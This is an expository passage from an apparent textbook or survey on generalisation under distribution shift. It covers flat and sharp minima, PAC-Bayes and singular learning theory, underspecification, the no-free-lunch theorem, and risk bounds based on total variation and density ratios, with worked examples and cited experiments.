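Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that the same function can correspond to a flat minimum or a sharp one. Their argument applies to networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the weights into a ReLU by a positive number α and dividing the weights out of it by α leaves the network's output unchanged for every input.

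The simplest example is f(x) = b × max(0, ax), trained to output 1 when x = 1. With squared loss and positive a, the training loss is (ab − 1)². At any minimum of this loss, the second derivatives with respect to a and b are 2b² and 2a², and their sum is the trace of the Hessian. The trace is 4 when a = b = 1 and 200.02 when a = 10 and b = 0.1, although the function is the same and so has the same risk under any distribution.

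Dinh and colleagues proved that one can make the largest curvature arbitrarily large in this way at any minimum where the Hessian is not zero. Flatness can also be defined as the volume of the connected region in which the loss stays within a fixed tolerance, but this volume is infinite for every non-trivial minimum of such a network, so it cannot distinguish between them.

The PAC-Bayes theorem still holds. As Dinh and colleagues point out, KL divergence, unlike flatness, is unaffected by reparameterisation, so rescaling π and ρ together leaves the bound the same. But if π is a fixed Gaussian with the same width in every direction, two parameter settings that compute the same function can have different bounds, both valid.

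One reply is to use a measure of flatness that rescaling cannot change. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) was an early proposal. Adaptive sharpness, which Andriushchenko and colleagues studied, makes the noise in each weight proportional to that weight's size. For small noise, its average-case version depends on the sum over all weights of the curvature times the squared weight. In the example, this sum is 2b²a² + 2a²b², which equals 4 at both minima. Adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of a classifier's outputs. If a classifier already labels every training example correctly, scaling up its outputs can keep lowering its adaptive sharpness under the usual cross-entropy loss. Normalising the outputs removes this effect.

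The other reply is that sharp copies of a good function exist, but ordinary training seldom stays at them. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) reports experiments in which rescaling a network in the middle of training caused a spike in sharpness. The steep gradients then drove stochastic gradient descent off the minimum, and it soon settled on nearly the same function as before. The paper favours a different measure, the probability that randomly chosen weights produce the function, because it does not depend on which copy training has reached.

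### A weight that the training data never use

An invariant measure of flatness would still be a property of the loss on the training examples, which come from P. The following model has two inputs and two weights:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The true label is always x₁, and x₂ is zero in every training example. Under the squared loss,

R_P(w) = (w₁ − 1)² × E_P[x₁²]

Neither the loss on the training sample nor the loss under P depends on w₂, so both are exactly flat in that direction. The gradient with respect to w₂ is 2(f(x) − x₁)x₂, which is zero for every training example. Gradient descent therefore moves w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ at its initial value, however long training lasts.

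Now suppose that under Q the input x₂ has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with x₁, whose own distribution has not changed. Then

R_Q(w) = R_P(w) + w₂²

If w₂ started at 3, the trained model has a risk of 0 under P and 9 under Q. This is covariate shift, since the true label is still x₁ under Q.

The PAC-Bayes bound does not reflect the risk that w₂ poses under distribution shift. Since w₂ has not moved, ρ and π can have the same distribution along it, so it adds nothing to the divergence. Noise in w₂ adds nothing to the training loss either. The bound on R_P is therefore as tight as it would be without w₂, which is correct because w₂ does not affect the loss on data from P.

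The intuition about wide valleys fails here because covariate shift changes the shape of the valley. For a linear model with squared loss, the curvature along weight i is twice the average of x_i², so it depends only on the inputs. Along w₂, the curvature is 0 under P and 2 under Q. Flatness does help under a simple form of concept shift, where the inputs keep their distribution but the true rule changes from u·x to (u + v)·x. Then R_Q(w) = R_P(w − v), which means the loss surface moves by v without changing shape, so a model at the bottom of a wide valley still has a low loss if v is small.

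Weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step, fixes the problem in this example. The training loss does not depend on w₂, so weight decay drives w₂ towards zero, and the model ignores x₂ under Q. (Weight decay also leaves w₁ slightly below 1.) This works only because the true label does not depend on x₂. If the true label were x₁ + 3x₂, the training data would be identical, but the model's risk under Q would rise by (w₂ − 3)². Weight decay would then cause a rise of 9, while the starting value of 3 that was unlucky in the earlier case would cause none.

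*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) shows the same effect in neural networks. In MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, so the weights attached to them don't affect predictions on the training data. A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of many settings of the weights, in proportion to their posterior probability. The paper proves that if the prior treats a weight attached to a corner pixel as independent of the others, its posterior is the same as its prior. When noise lights up the corners of a test image, the network therefore multiplies the noise by random weights. In the linear example, averaging over a prior centred on zero would cancel the random values of w₂, but in a network with ReLUs the effects of the random weights do not cancel. Ordinary training with a penalty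 on the size of the weights drives the corner weights to zero.

For one network trained on CIFAR-10, the Bayesian average was over 5 percentage points more accurate on ordinary test images than the single most probable setting of the weights. On heavily pixelated images, its accuracy was 44%, against 69% for the single setting. Izmailov and colleagues traced the problem to linear dependencies among the input features, the simplest being a pixel that is always black. They propose a prior that keeps first-layer weights small in directions where the training inputs do not vary. This improved accuracy under shift, but like weight decay it favours the assumption that such directions do not matter.

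### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, replaces local curvature with the volume of good weights. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains it for a Bayesian learner with a prior over the weights and a model that can represent P exactly. Let D(w) be the KL divergence between P and the distribution that the model with weights w predicts, so that D(w) = 0 when the model is exactly right. Let v(ε) be the prior probability of weights with D(w) ≤ ε. As ε tends to zero, and for suitably smooth models,

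v(ε) ≈ constant × ε^r × (ln(1/ε))^(m − 1)

The exponent r is the learning coefficient and m is its multiplicity. A smaller r means that nearly optimal weights are more plentiful. If there is one weight and D(w) = w², the nearly optimal weights form an interval of length 2√ε, so r = 1/2. An ordinary bowl in d dimensions has r = d/2. If there are two weights and D = a²b², the nearly optimal weights lie near the two axes and cover an area of order √ε × ln(1/ε), so m = 2 and r is 1/2 instead of the 1 of a two-dimensional bowl. In the example with the unused input, the nearly optimal weights form a strip around the line w₁ = 1, so r = 1/2.

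Watanabe's theorem concerns the free energy F_n, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model, averaged over its prior, assigns to the whole sample. For n independent examples from P,

F_n = nS_n + r ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a term that stays bounded

where nS_n is the value that P itself would achieve. The difference F_(n+1) − F_n is the model's loss on example n + 1 after it has learned from the first n. The term r ln n grows by about r/n at that step, so the model's expected excess loss on the next example is about r/n. This calculation requires example n + 1 to come from P as well. In the two-weight example, the unused weight halves the predicted excess loss under P, from 1/n to 1/(2n), compared with a model whose data determine both weights. It does not limit the loss under Q.

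The learning coefficient can also vary between regions of weight space. *Patterning* (2026) describes this local coefficient as determining which of several equally accurate solutions the posterior favours. If two solutions fit equally well but have local coefficients of 5 and 10, then with 10,000 examples the posterior favours the first by a factor of about 10,000⁵, or 10²⁰, ignoring constants and logarithms. This may help predict which solution a learner finds, but that solution could still be wrong under Q, because the solutions are equally accurate only under P. Levine also calls it an open question whether the theory predicts what gradient descent selects, since gradient descent is not Bayesian learning.

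Watanabe and co-authors also studied the case where the training and test distributions differ. *Asymptotic Bayesian Generalization Error When Training and Test Distributions Are Different* (Yamazaki, Kawanabe and colleagues, 2007) derives an upper bound on the Bayesian error under shift and shows that lower-order terms, negligible without shift, become important. This may be because, if the last example comes from Q, the two free energies in F_(n+1) − F_n no longer belong to samples from one distribution, so terms that used to cancel may remain. The paper also proposes a criterion for choosing a model under a particular change of distribution, and the calculation has to include that change. *Experimental Bayesian Generalization Error of Non-regular Models under Covariate Shift* (Yamazaki and Watanabe, 2007) reports follow-up experiments. There are also versions of the Bayesian argument that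 don't assume i.i.d. data, for learners that keep learning from the data they encounter.

Critics object that the theory does not explain generalisation even within P, because a function with a large volume of weights need not be simple. Their example is a polynomial of degree four with 15 weights. The coefficient of x⁴ is a single weight, that of x³ is a product of two weights, and so on down to the constant term, which is a product of five. Suppose the only data point is x = 1, y = 1, which both f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ fit. To represent x⁴, the model must make the constant term zero, which it can do by setting any one of five weights to zero and leaving the other four free. The formula for v(ε) gives both functions a learning coefficient of 5/2, but a multiplicity of 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant. The prior volume within ε of x⁴ is therefore larger by a factor of order (ln(1/ε))⁴, so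 the learner is more likely to choose x⁴ even though the constant seems simpler.

Defenders of the theory reply that the learning coefficient measures how hard a function is to represent in a particular model, not how complex it is in the abstract. They also argue that in neural networks, simpler functions are probably easier to represent. If a narrow network generated the data, a wider one has spare neurons whose weights can vary freely, so simple data leave a large volume of weights that fit well. The critics accept that networks probably favour simple functions, but regard this as an additional premise that explains the generalisation. The premise seems necessary, since the polynomial satisfies the theory's assumptions but lacks the preference for simplicity. Even with this premise, the r/n result requires the next example to come from P.

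### A sharpness bound for a different distribution

Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, did prove a bound on R_Q(h) that involves sharpness. They divide the space of labelled examples into K cells. A model is robust, in their sense, if its loss on any example differs by at most γ from its loss on a training example in the same cell. Let M be the largest possible loss, and let T be a sample from Q of the same size n as the training sample S. With probability at least 1 − δ,

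R_Q(h) ≤ R_S(h) + M × d(S, T) + 2γ + 3M × √[(2K ln 2 + 2 ln(2/δ)) / n]

The term d(S, T) is the sum, over all cells, of the absolute difference between the shares of S and T in each cell. If customers' photographs differ from the developer's only within cells, d(S, T) is close to zero and γ accounts for the change. If all of T falls in cells with no training examples, d(S, T) is 2 and the bound exceeds the largest possible loss.

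Sharpness enters through a second theorem, which bounds γ. Zou and colleagues define sharpness as the squared size of the weights times the trace of the Hessian. They can relate changes in the inputs to changes in the weights because a network multiplies the two together. In a linear model, for instance, stretching an input by 1% has the same effect as stretching every weight by 1%. Their theorem requires several further assumptions:

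- The network has one hidden layer of ReLUs with random, fixed weights, and training adjusts only the output weights.
- The loss is convex in the network's output, and within each cell its second derivatives with respect to the input change at a limited rate.
- In each cell, the training example with the largest loss lies close to a point where the loss is at its minimum.

This measure differs from plain flatness because it includes the squared size of the weights. In the two-weight example it is proportional to 1 + w₂², so it depends on the unused weight. In ridge regression, which penalises large weights, Zou and colleagues found that a stronger penalty lowered this measure of sharpness and led to a smaller rise in test loss as they rotated the true coefficients away from those in training. But by their formula, the penalty increases the trace of the Hessian. The measure falls because the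 weights shrink, so the experiment is stronger evidence for small weights than for flat minima.

Computing the bound also requires the sample T. Because the cells divide inputs together with their labels, counting the members of T in each cell generally requires labelled examples from Q. A developer who has those can use the test-set bound instead. In one synthetic experiment, Zou and colleagues used 500 training examples and 1,000 cells. With δ = 0.05 and a loss between 0 and 1, the last term of their bound is about 5.0, whereas the margin of a test-set bound with 500 new examples from Q is 0.055. Reducing the last term to 0.1 with 1,000 cells would take about 1.25 million examples. The theorem is more useful for explaining when flatness should help. The test examples must fall mostly in the same cells as the training examples, and the loss must vary little within each cell.

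### Sharpness and accuracy in experiments

Zou and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits at five of six rotation angles and tested them on the sixth. As expected, models at flatter minima were more accurate on the unseen angle across four training methods.

A much larger experiment found this pattern for some shifts and the opposite for others. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Generalization Measures Beyond IID*, trained small and medium-sized image classifiers in over 10,000 configurations. They computed more than 40 measures, including several kinds of sharpness, from each trained model and its training data. They tested whether each measure ranked the models by the difference between training and test accuracy, which combines the sampling gap and the shift gap. To separate the effects of different training choices, they averaged rank correlations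 calculated while varying one setting at a time.

Nakai and colleagues found that, for networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, sharper models tended to have larger gaps, both on ordinary test images and on images with artificial corruptions such as noise and blur. The correlation was often stronger on the corrupted images. They then trained models on some domains of PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and VLCS (photographs from four sources), and tested them on another domain from the same dataset. Sharpness was again among the strongest predictors, but here sharper models had smaller gaps.

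A developer who chose the flattest model would therefore tend to reduce the gap in one case and increase it in the other. The reason for the reversal is unclear because the experiments differed in two ways. The CIFAR-10 networks started from random weights and faced artificial corruptions, while the PACS and VLCS networks were pretrained on ImageNet and faced natural changes of domain. Nakai and colleagues suggest that pretraining places a model in a broad flat region, where adapting to a task may require a sharper minimum.

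Evidence from other fine-tuned models fits this suggestion. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024) examined CLIP models, which learn from paired images and text, after fine-tuning on ImageNet. The flatter ones consistently did worse out of distribution. But fine-tuning cannot be the whole explanation. Andriushchenko and colleagues also compared 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, and the correlation between adaptive sharpness and error was close to zero or negative (sharper models made fewer errors), both on ImageNet and on shifted versions of it.

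Andriushchenko and colleagues found that sharpness correlated more reliably with training settings, such as the learning rate, than with generalisation. A setting that lowers sharpness may improve accuracy in one experiment and reduce it in another. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) also found that weight decay and data augmentation often led to sharper minima, sometimes with better accuracy and robustness. They attribute this partly to the function being learned, because in their synthetic tasks a tighter decision boundary could increase sharpness even when the model generalised perfectly.

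Measures of this kind can also miss large differences between datasets even without distribution shift. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained the same type of network on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. A widely used PAC-Bayes measure gave nearly identical values for all three, although the test errors clearly differed and fell at different rates as the training sets grew.

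## Why training data leave behaviour elsewhere undetermined

If two functions agree on the support of P, they have the same risk under P and fit every training sample equally well, however large it is. Outside the support, they can differ by any amount. The unused weight in the linear model was one example, but the problem does not depend on the kind of model. No theorem that uses only data from P can establish which of the two functions is right elsewhere.

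### Two labelling rules for the same photographs

Suppose that all the developer's photographs show animals outdoors and all the customers' photographs show them indoors. Let f be the rule that labels every cat "cat" and every dog "dog". Let g be a rule that agrees with f outdoors but swaps the two labels indoors. The two rules give every sample from P the same labels, so the developer gets the same data, and trains the same model h, whichever rule is true. On each indoor photograph, h agrees with exactly one of the rules. Under the zero-one loss, then,

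(R_Q(h) if f is true) + (R_Q(h) if g is true) = 1

At least one of these risks is 50% or more. The equation does not include the sample size n, so adding more outdoor photographs does not change this.

An upper bound on R_Q(h) that uses only data from P and must hold for every labelling rule is vacuous. For any finished model h, some rule gives the correct labels outdoors and contradicts h on every indoor photograph. If that rule is true, R_Q(h) is 100%, but the data from P are unchanged. A bound valid at 95% confidence must therefore equal 100% for at least 95% of samples. With the squared loss, which has no maximum, no finite bound is possible. From unlabelled photographs from Q, we could detect that the inputs had changed, but not which rule held indoors.

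Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022), in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, proved a related result about representations, the internal codes that a network computes from its inputs before it predicts a label. They assumed access to the exact risk under P, which removes the sampling gap. They showed that for every test distribution outside the support of P on which a learned representation does better than a constant one, which gives every input the same code and so discards all information, there are many on which it does worse.

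### A sine wave and a polynomial

The rule that swaps cats and dogs indoors is obviously artificial. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, use two more natural candidates, sin(x) and its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial:

T(x) = x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!

Training inputs lie between −π and π, where the root-mean-square difference between the sine and the polynomial is 0.0016, about 0.2% of the sine's typical size. Test inputs lie between π and 3π. The sine is 0 at both 2π and 3π, but the polynomial is about 11.9 at 2π and about 796 at 3π.

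Because the functions differ slightly inside the window, sufficiently precise measurements could separate them. Aguilar and colleagues calculated how much noise prevents this. Suppose a learner has n measurements with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and the root-mean-square difference between the candidates is ε. Then for any method of choosing between them, there is at least one candidate that the method identifies correctly with probability no greater than

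Φ(√n × ε / (2σ))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 1 and 10,000 measurements, this limit is 53%, barely better than a coin toss. It does not reach 95% until there are about 4 million measurements. If the two functions agree exactly in the window, ε is zero and the limit is 50% for every n. A simple pair of this kind is the constant 0 and a function that is 0 up to the edge of the window and then rises in a straight line.

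Aguilar and colleagues trained several learners on one function, without noise, and compared the predictions with both functions. Each error below is the average absolute error as a percentage of the average absolute value of the function used for comparison. SINDy, as used here, fits a polynomial with few terms.

| Learner and its inputs | Trained on | Error inside the window | Error outside, if the sine is true | Error outside, if the polynomial is true |
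|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, given x | Sine | 0.3% | 155.9% | 100.6% |
| Neural network, given sin x and cos x | Sine | 0.3% | 0.3% | 99.8% |
| Neural network, given x | Polynomial | 0.6% | 154.3% | 100.5% |
| SINDy, given x | Polynomial | 0.0% | over 9,999% | 0.0% |

The network that received x followed neither function outside the window. It predicted a smooth curve that eventually levelled off, and its error was about the same whichever function had generated the training data.

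The features sin x and cos x help because they have the same values at x and at x − 2π. Every test input between π and 3π therefore has the same features as a training input between −π and π. In these coordinates, the test inputs lie in the support of the training inputs, so predicting their outputs requires only interpolation. Ruan and colleagues prove a general version of this for discrete inputs, assuming that the best prediction for each input stays the same across distributions. Roughly, success on P carries over to the other distributions if the representation has the same support under all of them and still allows the best predictions.

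The features assume that the function repeats every 2π. The sine does, but the polynomial does not, and the same network has an error of 99.8% on it. The sine is also unusually easy, since one of the two features is the target function itself. Good performance inside the window does not confirm the assumption. In a related test with periodic functions of several variables, Aguilar and colleagues gave a network features whose frequency was 10% too low. Its error was lower on the training distribution than with the correct frequency (0.004 against 0.008), but much higher outside it (0.258 against 0.008).

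Pretraining can supply the same kind of assumption. When Aguilar and colleagues gave TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, values of the sine from inside the window, it continued them with an error of 8.9%. When they gave it values of the polynomial instead, it continued them as a sine wave, with an error of 9.5% against the sine and 99.8% against the polynomial.

They also tested cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model to part of the sample and scores it on the rest. Over 300 runs on sine data, it chose the periodic features from four candidates 244 times and polynomial features 56 times. Scoring the candidates on a thin strip of data just beyond the window led to the right choice every time, because the candidates had begun to diverge there.

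### Inputs that are rare under P

Real training distributions seldom exclude an input completely, but a very small probability has almost the same effect. Suppose one in a million of the developer's photographs comes from a night-vision camera. The chance that a sample of 100,000 contains none is (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 90%. The developer would need about 3 million photographs for a 95% chance of including at least one. Mislabelling every such photograph raises a model's risk under P by at most 0.000001. The margin of the test-set bound for 100,000 photographs, at 95% confidence, is 0.0039, nearly 4,000 times as large. Yet the same model would mislabel every photograph for a customer who monitors pets only at night.

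Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, proved a result of this kind for in-context learning, a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt. After "Gandhi was Indian" and "Jefferson was American", the model should complete the next name with a nationality. They built on work by Xie and colleagues, who assumed that each training document comes from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unseen states and emits a word at each step. Xie and colleagues showed that a model that matches the distribution of these documents exactly will learn in context, given enough examples in the prompt.

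Reizinger and colleagues construct a second model, M, that matches P almost exactly but gives the wrong answer:

1. M agrees with P on all text except the final answer after a prompt of n examples in the standard format.
2. There, M takes the two most probable answers and moves just enough probability from the first to the second to reverse their order. If the most probable answer was the right one, M now prefers a wrong one.
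3. The probability of the first answer falls by at most a factor of about two, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖M) is at most about ln 2 times the probability that P produces text in this format.
4. Each further example requires another separator in exactly the right place, so that probability is at most cⁿ for some c below 1.

The divergence, which is M's expected excess loss under P, therefore shrinks exponentially as n grows. If c is 1/2 and the prompt has 20 examples, the divergence is less than one millionth. A low test loss does not imply in-context learning, even with unlimited data. However, the proof shows only that such a model exists, not that training is likely to find it. Each M also fails only on prompts with one particular number of examples.

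### Strings of a's and b's

Reizinger and colleagues also tested how a trained model behaves where the loss does not determine its behaviour. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on strings of a's followed by equally many b's, such as aabb and aaabbb. These strings obey a counting rule, that the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and an order rule, that no a follows a b. They then gave the model eight-letter prompts that already broke the order rule. Such a prompt has probability zero under P, so P does not define a correct completion and the loss does not depend on how the model completes it. But the model could still obey the counting rule by adding a's or b's until their numbers were equal.

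On average over 20 random seeds, 43.7% of the completed strings obeyed the counting rule, with a range from 33.9% to 62.9%. Reizinger and colleagues then trained two more versions with an additional loss on prompts that broke the order rule, one using completions with unequal counts and the other using completions with equal counts.

| Training | Loss on held-out strings from P | Completions with equal counts |
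|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| With unequal completions | 0.0223 | 0% |
| With equal completions | 0.0199 | 83% |

The losses are nearly the same, but the behaviour ranges from complete failure to frequent success. The two further versions show that we cannot tell from a model's loss under P which behaviour it has. They don't show what ordinary training might produce, because the additional examples came from outside the support of P.

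A follow-up paper, *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024), compared several types of network on the same strings. The networks discussed below all followed both rules perfectly on ordinary prompts. The LSTM is an older recurrent network, the xLSTM is a recent extension of it, and Mamba is from a different family, the state-space models.

| Network | Test loss | Equal counts after a prompt that breaks the order rule |
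|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.022 | 66% |
| xLSTM | 0.019 | 44% |
| LSTM | 0.019 | 38% |
| Mamba | 0.019 | 30% |

The transformer had the highest test loss but followed the counting rule most often. Choosing each letter at random would give equal counts 15% of the time. Reizinger and colleagues put chance at zero, which they measured on an untrained network. The networks' percentages are somewhat inflated, since Mészáros and colleagues recorded the highest accuracy each one reached during training.

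Which model did better depended on the language. When the language was b's followed by an even number of a's, the LSTM kept the number of a's even in every completion of a rule-breaking prompt, while the transformer did so in only 7%. But the transformer also failed on most ordinary prompts in this language, so its result is not purely a failure to extrapolate.

### Inductive bias

A learner's inductive bias is its preference among functions that fit the training data equally well. It can come from the network's design, the training procedure, the choice of features or earlier training on other data. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% to inductive bias, since the loss did not train the transformer to count letters after a prompt that broke the order rule.

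A Bayesian learner makes the role of this preference explicit. Its relative confidence in two functions f and g after seeing the data is

posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the data under f / probability of the data under g)

If f and g agree on the support of P, the last factor is always 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds after any amount of data. Mészáros and colleagues propose a prior that halves an explanation's weight for each additional bit in the shortest program that computes it. An explanation whose program is 10 bits shorter then has odds of 1,024 to 1 over an equally accurate one, however large the sample. Nobody can compute this prior exactly, and they intend it as an ideal to compare real models with. They found some resemblance in the transformer, which first learned to put a's before b's, which they regard as the simpler rule, and only later learned to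 match the numbers of a's and b's.

A preference for simplicity can explain why networks often extrapolate sensibly, but it doesn't guarantee it. The shortest program depends on the programming language, and the sine is simpler than its Taylor polynomial only if the language includes a sine function or a short way to compute one. The simplest explanation may also be false outside the support of P. Whether a bias suits Q depends on Q, so a developer cannot confirm it with data from P.

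### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that the problem occurs in practical systems. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from P. Arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets the initial weights, then determine which model the developer gets.

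A simple example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average duration of infection D. Early in an epidemic, cases grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. The rate is 0.3 per day if β = 1.3 per day and D = 1 day, but also if β = 0.35 per day and D = 20 days. The standard equations predict that about 3% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and 58% in the second.

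D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points across the copies. On heavily pixelated images it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict which copies would do better on the pixelated ones.

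They found similar effects in other systems:

- Ten models that detected eye disease in retinal photographs differed more in accuracy on a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set.
- Versions of the language model BERT scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on a test of judging whether sentences have similar meanings. The correlation between their gender associations for occupations and US employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.
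- Among 1,000 genetic predictors of eye pressure that did about equally well on British participants, accuracy on that group was only weakly related to accuracy on other participants (a rank correlation of 0.135).

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the most accurate model under P has to rely on a misleading feature. In one dataset of skin lesions, doctors drew ink marks around the ones they judged cancerous. The marks improve predictions under P, so a larger sample would only strengthen a model's reliance on them. When a procedure is underspecified, by contrast, a model that works under Q may be among the best models under P, but the procedure does not favour it over the others.

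Variation between seeds accounts for only part of the accuracy lost under distribution shift. Pixelation reduced ResNet-50's average accuracy by 56 percentage points, far more than the difference between copies trained with different seeds. D'Amour and colleagues note that changing the seed explores only some of the equally accurate models, so their measurements probably understate how much the training data leave undetermined.

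Aguilar and colleagues later found the same sensitivity to seeds and showed that an appropriate assumption can remove much of it. They trained classifiers to recognise tumours in tissue images from three hospitals and measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random tumour image above a random normal one. The AUC was about 0.998 on the training hospitals and 0.754 on a new hospital, where the standard deviation over five seeds was 0.059. Converting all images to the same stain colours raised the AUC on the new hospital to 0.984 and reduced the standard deviation to 0.001. This conversion assumes that stain differences between hospitals are irrelevant to the diagnosis. A random recolouring of the same mathematical form reduced the AUC to 0.631.

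### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem of 1996 shows that, for tasks with two labels, every learner has an average accuracy of 50% on unseen inputs if each possible labelling is equally likely. For example, if there are ten possible photographs and the learner has seen the labels of six, the other four can be labelled in 16 ways. Any prediction for one of those four is right in eight of these labellings and wrong in the other eight, so under this assumption the six known labels don't help the learner predict the rest.

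A second version, by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, shows that for every learner there is a task on which that learner probably does badly, even though another learner does perfectly on it. Unlike the first, this version doesn't average over tasks.

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) reply that real tasks do not resemble a uniform draw from all labellings. Fewer than one in a million uniformly random strings of bits can be shortened by 21 bits or more. Real labels are much more compressible. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of several datasets, including CIFAR-10, and the result was much shorter than a plain list of the labels, even counting the description of the network.

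In experiments, neural networks tended to prefer simple patterns. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave higher probability to number sequences with short formulas, and so did language models with random, untrained weights. Networks designed for images also learned from tables of airline delays and advertising clicks when the tables were rearranged as pictures. If most real tasks are simple and most networks prefer simple functions, one learner can do well on many tasks.

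This is a good reply to the claim that learning is impossible in general. It is a much weaker reason to trust a model under distribution shift, and Goldblum and colleagues distinguish the tasks in the theorem from failures on out-of-distribution inputs. A similar reply applies to the result by Ruan and colleagues, because unfavourable test distributions can be numerous without being likely. But the sine and the polynomial are both smooth and have short descriptions. As Aguilar and colleagues point out, assuming that the truth is smooth or simple is enough to escape Wolpert's theorem, but this assumption doesn't rule out either function. To choose between them, a learner needs either data from beyond the window or an assumption that favours one of them.

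## Bounds that add a term for the difference between distributions

If Q is close enough to P, the risk under P limits the risk under Q. Researchers have proved several such bounds, which differ mainly in how they measure closeness. Strict measures give simple guarantees, but they are often hard to estimate and too large to be useful. More lenient measures are easier to estimate, but the bound then needs another term that depends on labels from Q.

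### Total variation distance

The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if their supports do not overlap. Write p(z) and q(z) for the probabilities of a labelled example z under P and Q, and suppose that the loss always lies between 0 and M. Then

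R_Q(h) − R_P(h) = Σ [q(z) − p(z)] × ℓ(h, z)

≤ M × Σ [q(z) − p(z)], over only those z with q(z) > p(z)

= M × TV(P, Q)

The inequality comes from dropping the negative terms and replacing each remaining loss with M. The last line holds because the examples with q(z) > p(z) make up the event on which P and Q differ most. The shift gap is therefore at most the distance times the range of the loss.

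The bound is useful for small shifts. If 95% of the customers' photographs come from P and the other 5% were taken indoors, the distance is at most 0.05. A classifier that mislabels 5% of photographs from P then mislabels at most 10% of the customers' photographs, however badly it does indoors. But if all the customers' photographs were taken indoors and all the developer's were taken outdoors, the distance is 1 and the bound is vacuous. Adding indoor photographs to the training distribution until they make up 2% of P barely helps, because the distance is still at least 0.98.

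*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) raises two objections to this measure. It covers every possible event, including events unrelated to the errors of any model the learner might choose. It is also impossible to estimate accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. For example, two collections of photographs from the same source will probably have no photograph in common, so comparing them directly gives a distance of 1 even though the true distance is 0.

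The total variation term can be added to any standard bound. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, add it to a PAC-Bayes bound. Their prior π is the distribution of a language model's weights before fine-tuning, and their posterior ρ is the distribution afterwards. With probability at least 1 − δ,

average of R_Q under ρ ≤ PAC-Bayes bound on the average of R_P under ρ + M × TV(P, Q)

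More training examples tighten the PAC-Bayes bound but leave the distance between the distributions unchanged. Liu and colleagues use this to interpret experiments in which they fine-tuned models on mathematics problems and measured difficulty by the length of the worked solution. For a fixed number of examples, training on problems of intermediate difficulty worked best, and the best difficulty rose as the number of examples grew. They suggest that harder problems require a larger change to the model, which increases the divergence between ρ and π, but also bring P closer to the harder test problems. With more data the divergence matters less, so harder problems become the better choice.

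The explanation is plausible, but total variation does not capture it well. In one set of experiments, Liu and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by its number of arithmetic operations and used a test set with equal numbers of problems at each level from 2 to 20. The distance between P and Q is 18/19, or about 0.95, whether every training problem has six operations or every one has fourteen. The distance term is therefore nearly vacuous in both cases, and it does not reflect the finding that models trained on different difficulties did well on different test problems. Total variation depends only on how much P and Q overlap on the same problems, so a problem with fifteen operations counts as no more similar to one with fourteen than to one with six.

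### Density ratios and broad training mixtures

Another way to express closeness is to assume that no labelled example is more than B times as probable under Q as under P. For any loss that is never negative,

R_Q(h) = Σ p(z) × [q(z)/p(z)] × ℓ(h, z) ≤ B × R_P(h)

This bound multiplies the risk under P instead of adding to it, so it can be useful even when the total variation distance is large. If B is 100, the distance can be as high as 0.99, but a model with an error rate of 0.01% under P still has an error rate of at most 1% under Q. But B is infinite if Q puts any probability outside the support of P.

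One response to distribution shift is to make the training distribution so broad that it covers everything the model will meet, for example by training a language model on text from much of the internet. The density ratio shows how much this guarantees. Suppose P is a mixture, and a share a of its examples come from a component C, such as legal documents in one language. Every example is then at least a times as probable under P as under C, so B is at most 1/a and

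R_C(h) ≤ R_P(h) / a

The risk on a component with a weight of 0.5% can be up to 200 times the overall risk. A model that failed on every example from this component and on 0.5% of everything else would have an overall error rate of 0.5% + 99.5% × 0.5%, which is just under 1%.

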